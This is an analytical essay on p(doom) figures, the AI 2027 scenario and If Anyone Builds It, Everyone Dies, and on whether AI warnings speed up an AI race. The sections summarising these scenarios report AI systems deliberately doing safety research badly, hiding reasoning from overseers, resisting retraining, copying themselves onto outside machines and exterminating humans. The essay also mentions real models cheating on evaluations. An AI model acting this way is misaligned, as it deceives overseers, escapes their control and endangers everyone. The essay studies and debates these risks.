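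Estimates can depend more on who answers than on when they are asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40% to 60% band on a question adapted from Grace's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap from Grace's results partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, including the added word "unimpeded".

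Concern about extinction can almost disappear from survey results when the question changes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that they mostly are not. It asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats were not their main concern. But a researcher may believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The response rate was also only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

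In November 2026, Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get back the published guesses without learning how much they differ.

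### When two people both say 10%

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) wants people who worry about AI to drop the term. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that we die soon after somebody builds superintelligence. He says it has about ten other meanings.

Published figures support his complaint. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several researchers' estimates together, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives another from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure comes from an earlier period, when people usually discussed risks over a century.

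| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time limit or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | Existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone | Within about a century |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None reported |
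| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The yearly risk implied by a p(doom) estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction over a decade is a yearly risk of about 1.05%, because the yearly chance of survival is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%. The same 10% over a century is a yearly risk of about 0.105%. If a yearly risk of 1.05% continued for a century, the chance of extinction would be about 65%.

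So Hubinger's 10% implies a yearly risk ten times Ord's, even before allowing for the different outcomes they cover. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* noted that most discussions now concern the next ten years or less, whereas Ord's book covered the period to 2100. A reader who remembers "10%" from both periods might think the estimated risk hasn't changed.

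Even careful critics get the dates wrong. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" but then describes the estimate as a 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk.

The yearly risk is probably not constant, though it is convenient to assume so. If the danger comes from superintelligence, there may be little risk until somebody builds it and a great deal soon afterwards. Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving this decade and would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Ben is sure it will arrive but gives it only a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. If a laboratory then announces that it has built superintelligence, Anna's estimate rises to 50% and Ben's stays at 10%. Anna has good reason to want to prevent anyone from building it, while Ben might accept the risk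 for the benefits.

The outcomes being estimated vary just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of mass death at about 20%. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5% in her survey was for literal extinction. Some of their written comments suggest they had other disasters in mind.

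Assumptions about policy are the easiest to miss. Williams's estimate of 70% is for the case where no one slows AI development. If he thought that governments had an even chance of stepping in, and that this would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. A newspaper could accurately print either number. Hinton has given two figures for a different reason. He puts the risk above 50% on his own judgment, but lowers it to between 10% and 20% to allow for the views of people who disagree with him.

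### 800 million expected deaths

Kahn's casualty figures measured how bad a war would be, so they could show that a policy would save lives even if war came. p(doom) treats the loss as total and measures only its probability, so it can show only that a policy makes doom less likely. It also groups extinction and permanent disempowerment together, which Kahn would have disliked for the same reason he disliked the laureates' phrase "cease to exist".

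One can compare the two kinds of number by multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who would die. A 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die gives 800 million expected deaths.

Many people find it clarifying to put a number on extinction, because they can then compare an unlikely disaster with smaller, more likely ones and see that even a slight reduction in the risk could be worth a lot. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives this kind of argument for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his colleague Jacob Tsimerman founded. He argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

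The calculation works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the expected number of lives saved is about 800,000. Either result would easily justify funding an institute, but nobody could measure a change in risk that small. The expected number of deaths is equally uncertain. If we multiply 8 billion by the range that covered the middle 90% of Grace's respondents, it runs from zero to 5.6 billion.

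Others find the figure of 800 million obscene, partly because it describes an outcome that can't happen. In the scenario behind it, either nobody dies or everybody does, and 800 million is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probability. A reader who sees it beside Kahn's table may picture a terrible war with more than 7 billion survivors. The average also doesn't show that extinction, unlike other disasters, would leave nobody to bury the dead or have children.

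People also object to p(doom) because it sounds like a bet, and the laboratories have not asked the world's 8 billion people whether they accept the odds. Coxon accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". This objection is to the people taking the risk rather than to the arithmetic, which arguably strengthens the objection.

Researchers' calm tone also bothers people. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that safety researchers mean what they say. But he writes that if he believed in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year he would be out of his mind, and that Hubinger reported his figure like "a fun little factoid". Kahn's readers took his calm for cruelty, but Wennerberg thinks outsiders take the researchers' calm as a sign that they don't really believe what they say.

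That inference is weak. A yearly risk of 1.05% is roughly an American's chance of dying at about sixty, and most people that age go to work and plan holidays. But they aren't expecting their grandchildren to die on the same day. It is therefore reasonable to find the researchers' composure odd, though their composure isn't evidence about whether they are right.

### A hunch with a percent sign

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk quotes them as writing that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches better than anyone else's. She herself calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that weather forecasters rely on physics and centuries of records, and that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a hundred years of flights. Nobody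 has a record of extinctions caused by AI, or a tested theory to use in place of one.

Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance this decade and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so our survival favours the first forecaster by only 1.1 to 1.

Forecasters can at least test some of the beliefs behind their estimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked one group's predictions for the year and found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group had also given more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their record is some reason to trust them on how fast AI will improve, but it is very little evidence about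 whether human-level AI would kill anyone.

Grace accepts that the estimates are rough and that experts' answers are inconsistent, but replies that governments have to guess anyway. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it heavily, it is betting on how large the harms will be. She would rather hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than leave the decision to an official's unstated guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, while conceding that nobody has access to an objective probability.

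Suppose a treaty would halve the chance of extinction but delay new medicines, causing 10 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so halving the chance would save, on average, 4 billion lives multiplied by the original chance. That is more than 10 million if the original chance is above 0.25%. A government that refuses the treaty because of those deaths is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anyone in the government has named a figure.

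The government doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 10%, because the treaty is worth having either way. It would still be worth having at 0.5%, a tenth of the researchers' median, but not at LeCun's estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as less than 0.01%. So a government can base a decision on a very unreliable number if the whole plausible range is on the same side of the break-even point. But the example also assumes that the treaty would halve the risk, and nobody has measured that either. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that assumption as much as to p(doom).

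A choice can also imply less than Grace's reply suggests. A government might require laboratories to report dangerous failures because the rule is cheap and would also help with ordinary accidents. Nobody could work out the government's p(doom) from that decision. Such policies avoid the dispute about numbers, but a long halt to AI development probably can't, because its costs are too high to justify without some view of the danger.

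The most damaging evidence against the estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own work. When its researchers asked one group for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Almost any threshold a government might set, including the 0.25% in the example, falls between those two answers.

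Grace replies that she knows of only one case of this effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. She also doubts that AI researchers write 5% when they mean almost nothing, since they could write 0 or 1 instead, and many gave figures well above 5%. These are good points, and the lightning example may have pulled the answers down. But someone could easily test this by asking AI researchers the question in both forms. Until then, the 5% is good evidence that many researchers don't regard extinction as absurd, but not that the chance is near one in twenty.

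Shendruk moves from the unreliability of p(doom) to the harms that AI is doing now, such as scams that use faked videos of politicians. Those harms deserve attention whatever the chance of extinction is. But if nobody has enough evidence to put that chance at 10%, the same objection applies to an estimate of 0.01%, and a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a guess.

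## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published online in April 2025, includes a date, a company and a country, unlike the paperclip maximizer. It describes month by month how an American company builds superintelligence by December 2027, and in one of its two endings the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contains its own extinction story. The two groups have similar fears but disagree about what a detailed story is good for.

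Daniel Kokotajlo led the work on *AI 2027*. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents *AI 2027* as its promised sequel.

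His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the forecasting leaderboard of RAND, where Kahn had worked. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked with them, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts. On the website, the others credit him with the fun parts of the story.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then discarded and written again the same way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Separate supplements explain its forecasts of computing power, timing, security and the goals AI systems might acquire.

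### From Agent-1 to the vote

The fictional company OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50 percent. That summer China's leader begins to merge the country's AI research into a single project beside a nuclear power station. By the end of the year AI does junior programmers' work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

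In February 2027 China steals Agent-2 by copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from about 25 servers in under two hours. In March OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, automates programming. Earlier models reasoned by writing notes in English that people could read, but Agent-3 passes itself long lists of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". By June the company is making a year's progress on algorithms every month.

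Agent-4 arrives in September, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a few areas, so it has learned to care about success and to treat honesty as a constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. The safety team gets a hint of this when it adds random noise to Agent-4 and the model gets better at some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. China is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

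### Two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself so useful that most senior officials come to rely on it. In 2028 Agent-5 directs the construction of robot factories. The next year the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which a shared successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals.

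AI 2027 describes the killing in one short paragraph. For about three months in 2030, the AI Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. Then it releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities", waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, while robots scan the victims' brains and store copies. A note adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably", a joke that could have come from one of Kahn's briefings.

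In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shuts it down and returns to models that think in readable English. The first of these models is much weaker than Agent-4, but people can see what is wrong with it and correct the next one. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, apparently safe. There is again a deal with China, though this time only the Chinese AI is misaligned. The authors don't recommend this course either.

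### Why they chose one story

*AI 2027* called its own task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. It said that claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, and that concrete ones would let people work out years later who had been right. In a 2026 podcast episode about the scenario, AXRP's *50*, Lifland added that people read a story to the end and find it more pressing than an abstract argument. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read the scenario, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

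Lifland accepted that every detail made the story less likely to come true. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, and said any other specific goals would also have been unlikely. But he explained that the team did not simply write down the most likely event for each month because that would make the story too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, yet there is a 63 percent chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. He thought the team's story was probably too calm as well.

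The detail also made AI 2027 harder to correct than a bare forecast, in which only one number would have had to change. Its date was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, but his estimate had moved later by the time they published. Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

### Eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admired AI 2027 as a thriller but rejected it as a forecast. He thought it persuaded through storytelling where it should have used evidence, since people love vivid scenarios but judge their probability badly (psychologists call one version of this the conjunction fallacy). He supposed that the story depended on eight unlikely events, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus wrote that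 he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's answer depends on the numbers he chose. He treated the steps as independent, but if an AI can program better than anyone, an AI that can do research better than anyone becomes more likely. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario would have about a 6 percent chance. Marcus was also estimating the probability of this particular future, down to the human-like pets the AI keeps at the end. Policymakers need the combined probability of all the futures that end in disaster, which is higher than that of any one of them.

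Marcus's complaint about mechanism is better. Each Agent in AI 2027 is smarter than the last, but he could not find an adequate account of how anyone builds it. The scenario relies on AI-generated training data, which works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to check such data on, say, a war between India and Pakistan. AI 2027 does describe techniques for getting past this, but they have to start working very well in early 2027.

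Marcus was wrong about the near future, though. He expected agents like Agent-1 to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

### A curve that reaches infinity

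Other critics examined the mathematics behind the date. The model used METR's measurements of the "time horizon", the length of programming task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. AI 2027 suggested the doublings might keep getting faster.

Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The horizon is then infinite, whether it started at a minute or a day. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on AI's present ability. With a constant doubling time of 7 months, AI would not be able to work alone for the length of a human career until the mid-2030s.

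The AI Futures Project pushed its model's median back by a year and a half in July 2025 and replaced an incorrectly drawn graph that December. In August 2026 it conceded that its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and that people strongly disagreed about the acceleration. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its median date for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, while his own estimate at publication was 2030.

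### Missing air filters

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, left the scenario's dates aside and questioned whether AI could kill humanity in the way it describes. He noted that medicine in the story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 have no good defence against a virus. He suggested that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and stronger immune systems by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, which he thought would stop even measles. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install the lamps and filters needed to clean indoor air.

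Buterin argued that the defences would not have to be perfect, because a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position. This is ordinary deterrence, since the AI would have something to lose by attacking.

By 2030 in the story, however, humans have no AI on their side. The Chinese AI has joined the American one, and Consensus-1 controls the factories and has captured governments and the media. Buterin admits that his defences need some local authorities the AI does not control, computers it cannot hack all at once, and people who still want to be defended. The disagreement is therefore mostly about 2027 and 2028, when one company gets far ahead and everyone starts to depend on its AI. Lifland thinks extinction is overdetermined after that, and that the virus is only one way it could happen. Buterin concludes that people should avoid creating such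 a dominant AI, even one they believe to be safe.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of p(doom), doubt that AI could change the world so quickly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect businesses, regulators and users to slow AI down in the same way, which would give people time to correct its failures.

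This is a strong objection to the robot factories of 2028. *AI 2027* avoids it by positing special economic zones that waive the usual bureaucratic requirements, and an AI that directly instructs the builders. The objection is weaker against the events of 2027, because OpenBrain can have its own AI write its code without needing customers or a regulator's permission.

That November the two camps published a joint essay on the AI Futures Project's blog describing their common ground. They agreed that AI would look like a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal. They still disagreed about how soon someone might build one.

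### Asking critics for a story

AI 2027 offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Later the AI Futures Project challenged anyone with a policy for advanced AI to subject it to "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out a plausible future in which governments adopt the policy and looking for where it fails. It counts against a plan if it works only when a major power acts against its own incentives, unless the plan's author can explain why the power would do so.

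The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how useful it can be to work out a scenario in detail. The team had wanted to write a version in which a longer pause gave researchers enough time to make AI safe, but Lifland said they could not make the necessary geopolitics believable. In the published version, the outcome depends on two or three months of extra time and a good deal of luck. Someone who simply calls for a pause never has to face this problem, because they don't have to say what China would do in the fourth month. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it described as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

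But one reader of the proposal pointed out that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. An author who wants a policy to succeed can rig the test by giving that authority to someone who would never have it in reality.

### Dates that moved both ways

Many people took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), but that their medians were later. Kokotajlo's had been 2028. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises another correction, which they published in January 2026 in response to press reports about their changing dates. The correction is accurate, but the authors chose the title that people misread.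 Kokotajlo complained of a "double bind", in which some people accused him of panicking and others said he was too calm to believe his own forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch, which had made a more cautious forecast, says the AI 2027 team drifted towards its position and then "snapped back".

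The forecast dates changed again in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the equivalent of the scenario's Agent-4, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

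That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and the same share of it were due to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by roughly a quarter. The story has about the same overall speed-up in early 2026, when algorithms improve 50 percent faster and account for half of progress. Reality would then be months behind the story instead of ahead of it.

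### How the story compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that such averages matter less than how much AI is speeding up AI research. In August, the estimated speedup was still well below the scenario's prediction, partly because the authors had decided that their starting estimate was too high. Their other predictions varied in accuracy.

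| In the story | The authors' assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI starts to automate programming in early 2026 | Very close |
| China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | Apparently had not happened |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power | Still reasonable |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents |
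| The public becomes much more concerned about AI | No progress in the survey they had chosen, their biggest error |

Most other forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Expecting more delays would have been the bigger mistake over this period, although Marcus had called it inexcusable to ignore AI's long history of broken promises.

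As with the forecasters Epoch AI checked, a good record on the speed of AI progress is hardly any evidence about extinction. AI 2027 based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and someone could do that correctly and still be wrong about Agent-4's goals. It warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain. No AI in the story plots against its makers until September 2027, so this prediction can't be checked yet.

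The cheating that METR and others have found in real models fits Agent-3, which tries to look good but isn't plotting against anyone. AI 2027 guesses that more training would turn such a system into Agent-4. It also concedes that if AI systems still reason in readable English when they automate research, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story should be more hopeful.

### Sable

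In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone. They argue that training will give it goals nobody chose, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer.

The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable thinks in a form that people can't read. It realises that further training would change its goals, so it finds a way to preserve them. After Galvanic puts it to work for customers, it copies itself onto outside computers and acquires money and human helpers. Eventually it releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they build more of both. Sable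 becomes far more intelligent, stops needing people, and uses up the Earth for its own purposes.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells readers not to treat its extinction scenario as a prediction. It argues that the outcome is easy to foresee but the route to it is not, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking each molecule. Likewise, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't name the moves that will beat him, but he can be sure he will lose.

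*AI 2027* also compares predicting Agent-4 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but draws the opposite conclusion. It says the project would have lost much of its value if it had just asserted that a very intelligent system would find some way to win.

The chess comparison also overlooks the fact that both players start with equal pieces. A program with only a king and two pawns could lose to a beginner with a full set, and Sable starts with only time on somebody else's computers. The authors need to show that intelligence can make up for such a bad start, and the story would help if they were willing to defend its steps.

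### What reviewers made of the book

The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed it as compelling. Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought its arguments were superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and Adam Becker complained in The Atlantic that the authors had not made a scientific case for their claims.

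The more useful criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who also worry about AI. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's argument relies on AI's abilities jumping so suddenly that lessons from weaker systems no longer apply, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection. He also thought the book relied too heavily on comparing training to evolution, since developers can choose what to reward, test the result and try again.

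Sable's overnight leap assumes the sudden jump that Collier questions, so it doesn't answer her objection. *AI 2027* does better because it includes the gradual learning she had in mind. OpenBrain builds several models in succession, tests each one and uses it to help oversee the next, but the method still fails. A reader may still think this happens too fast or that real companies would be more careful.

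### What a specific story exposes

Buterin could point out the contradiction between curing cancer and failing to stop a virus only because *AI 2027* put both in the same story. Its authors could report that they were wrong about China because they had said what China would do and when. Nobody can find a mistake like that in the sentence "AI could kill everyone," which also doesn't help an official who wants to prevent the disaster. A reader of *AI 2027* can ask whether companies should keep AI's reasoning readable, how well they guard their models, and who should sit on the committee that votes.

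This openness makes AI 2027 easier to dismiss. As with the paperclips, a critic who has refuted one detail may think he has refuted the danger, and if 2027 passes quietly, many people will stop listening, even if the forecast is only a few years off. Yudkowsky and Soares guard against this by saying in advance that the details of their story are not predictions. But readers will probably remember Sable's night on 200,000 chips better than the ice cube analogy, so the story can persuade them without Yudkowsky and Soares having to defend it.

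## Warnings that may speed up the AI race or shape AI systems

The missile gap showed that a mistaken belief about a rival can help produce real weapons. Critics of AI warnings worry about something similar, though they point to different mechanisms. A warning might convince governments that they must build superintelligence before their enemies do. It might attract talent and money to the work it warns about. And because language models learn from what people write, stories about hostile AI might make AI systems hostile.

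### Believing that the other side is racing

In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Americans began to talk about a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both the talk and a real race could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They granted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were already competing for a small number of researchers.

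The best-known account of the AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realize the importance of AGI, and he wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and power stations to stay ahead.

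A simple game shows how such a story could help cause a race. Suppose America and China each choose whether to race or go slowly. The first number in each box is the value of the result to America, and the second is the value to China.

| | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America goes slowly** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose America and China can each race to build AI or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If America thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is racing, going slowly is worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2.2. At 60 percent, going slowly is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. So an essay that raised America's estimate from 40 to 60 percent would make racing its best choice, even if China had no plans to race. China would then see America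 racing and do the same. Each would think it had been right about the other, but both would get 1 instead of 4.

These numbers are invented, and others give different results. If the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world permanently, racing alone might be worth 5, and racing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did. But if a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone, whoever built it, every box except the top left would be 0, and racing would never be better than going slowly.

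A government that believes all of Yudkowsky's warning has no reason to race, because it would expect to lose control of superintelligence even if it won. The danger is that a government will believe only that superintelligence will be enormously powerful, and assume that the winner will control it. Neither country wins in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but an official who reads it may not remember that part.

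### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, gives evidence that the race is a fiction. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, is mostly about getting existing industries to use AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The AI Futures Project itself also found that China apparently had not merged its companies' research, contrary to the prediction in *AI 2027*.

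Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones. Several Chinese companies also say openly that they want to build AGI, but they spend much less than US companies. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The belief that China is racing to superintelligence, if false, could be one of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies, but there is much less evidence that it is making itself true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules, but that is a single remark. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, but American limits on chip sales would give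 it a reason to do so even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

### Manhattan Project 2

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons implies a race to build it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists examples from Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model, because the United States started it partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, which Germany never came close to doing.

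Gibbons sees one useful parallel with nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can also make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. But most of the damage from a released AI model comes later, through people who misuse it, rather than within the hour as with a missile. She wants the US government to have time to deal with those threats, and an AI race would make that time hard to get.

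*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge University essay collection whose contributors worry less about whether the race story is accurate than about it becoming self-fulfilling. They are right that an inaccurate story can become self-fulfilling, but accuracy still matters a great deal. If China is racing, telling people so is ordinary intelligence work, and Biggs's test would clear those who gave the warning.

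### Founders who feared AI

Some of the people who build AI say that fear of it helped bring them into the business. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men helped found that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

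Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who has spent decades asking people not to do this. But the email is harder to dismiss, because he wrote it privately and before there was a company to advertise.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, so he did not enter it because of a warning. He soon saw serious risks and questioned whether to work on AI at all. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on the people who build it, which led to the founding of Anthropic. He thought the company's existence could make AI safer across the industry.

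Amodei calls his method a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people choose to work there because of it. He asks new recruits to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

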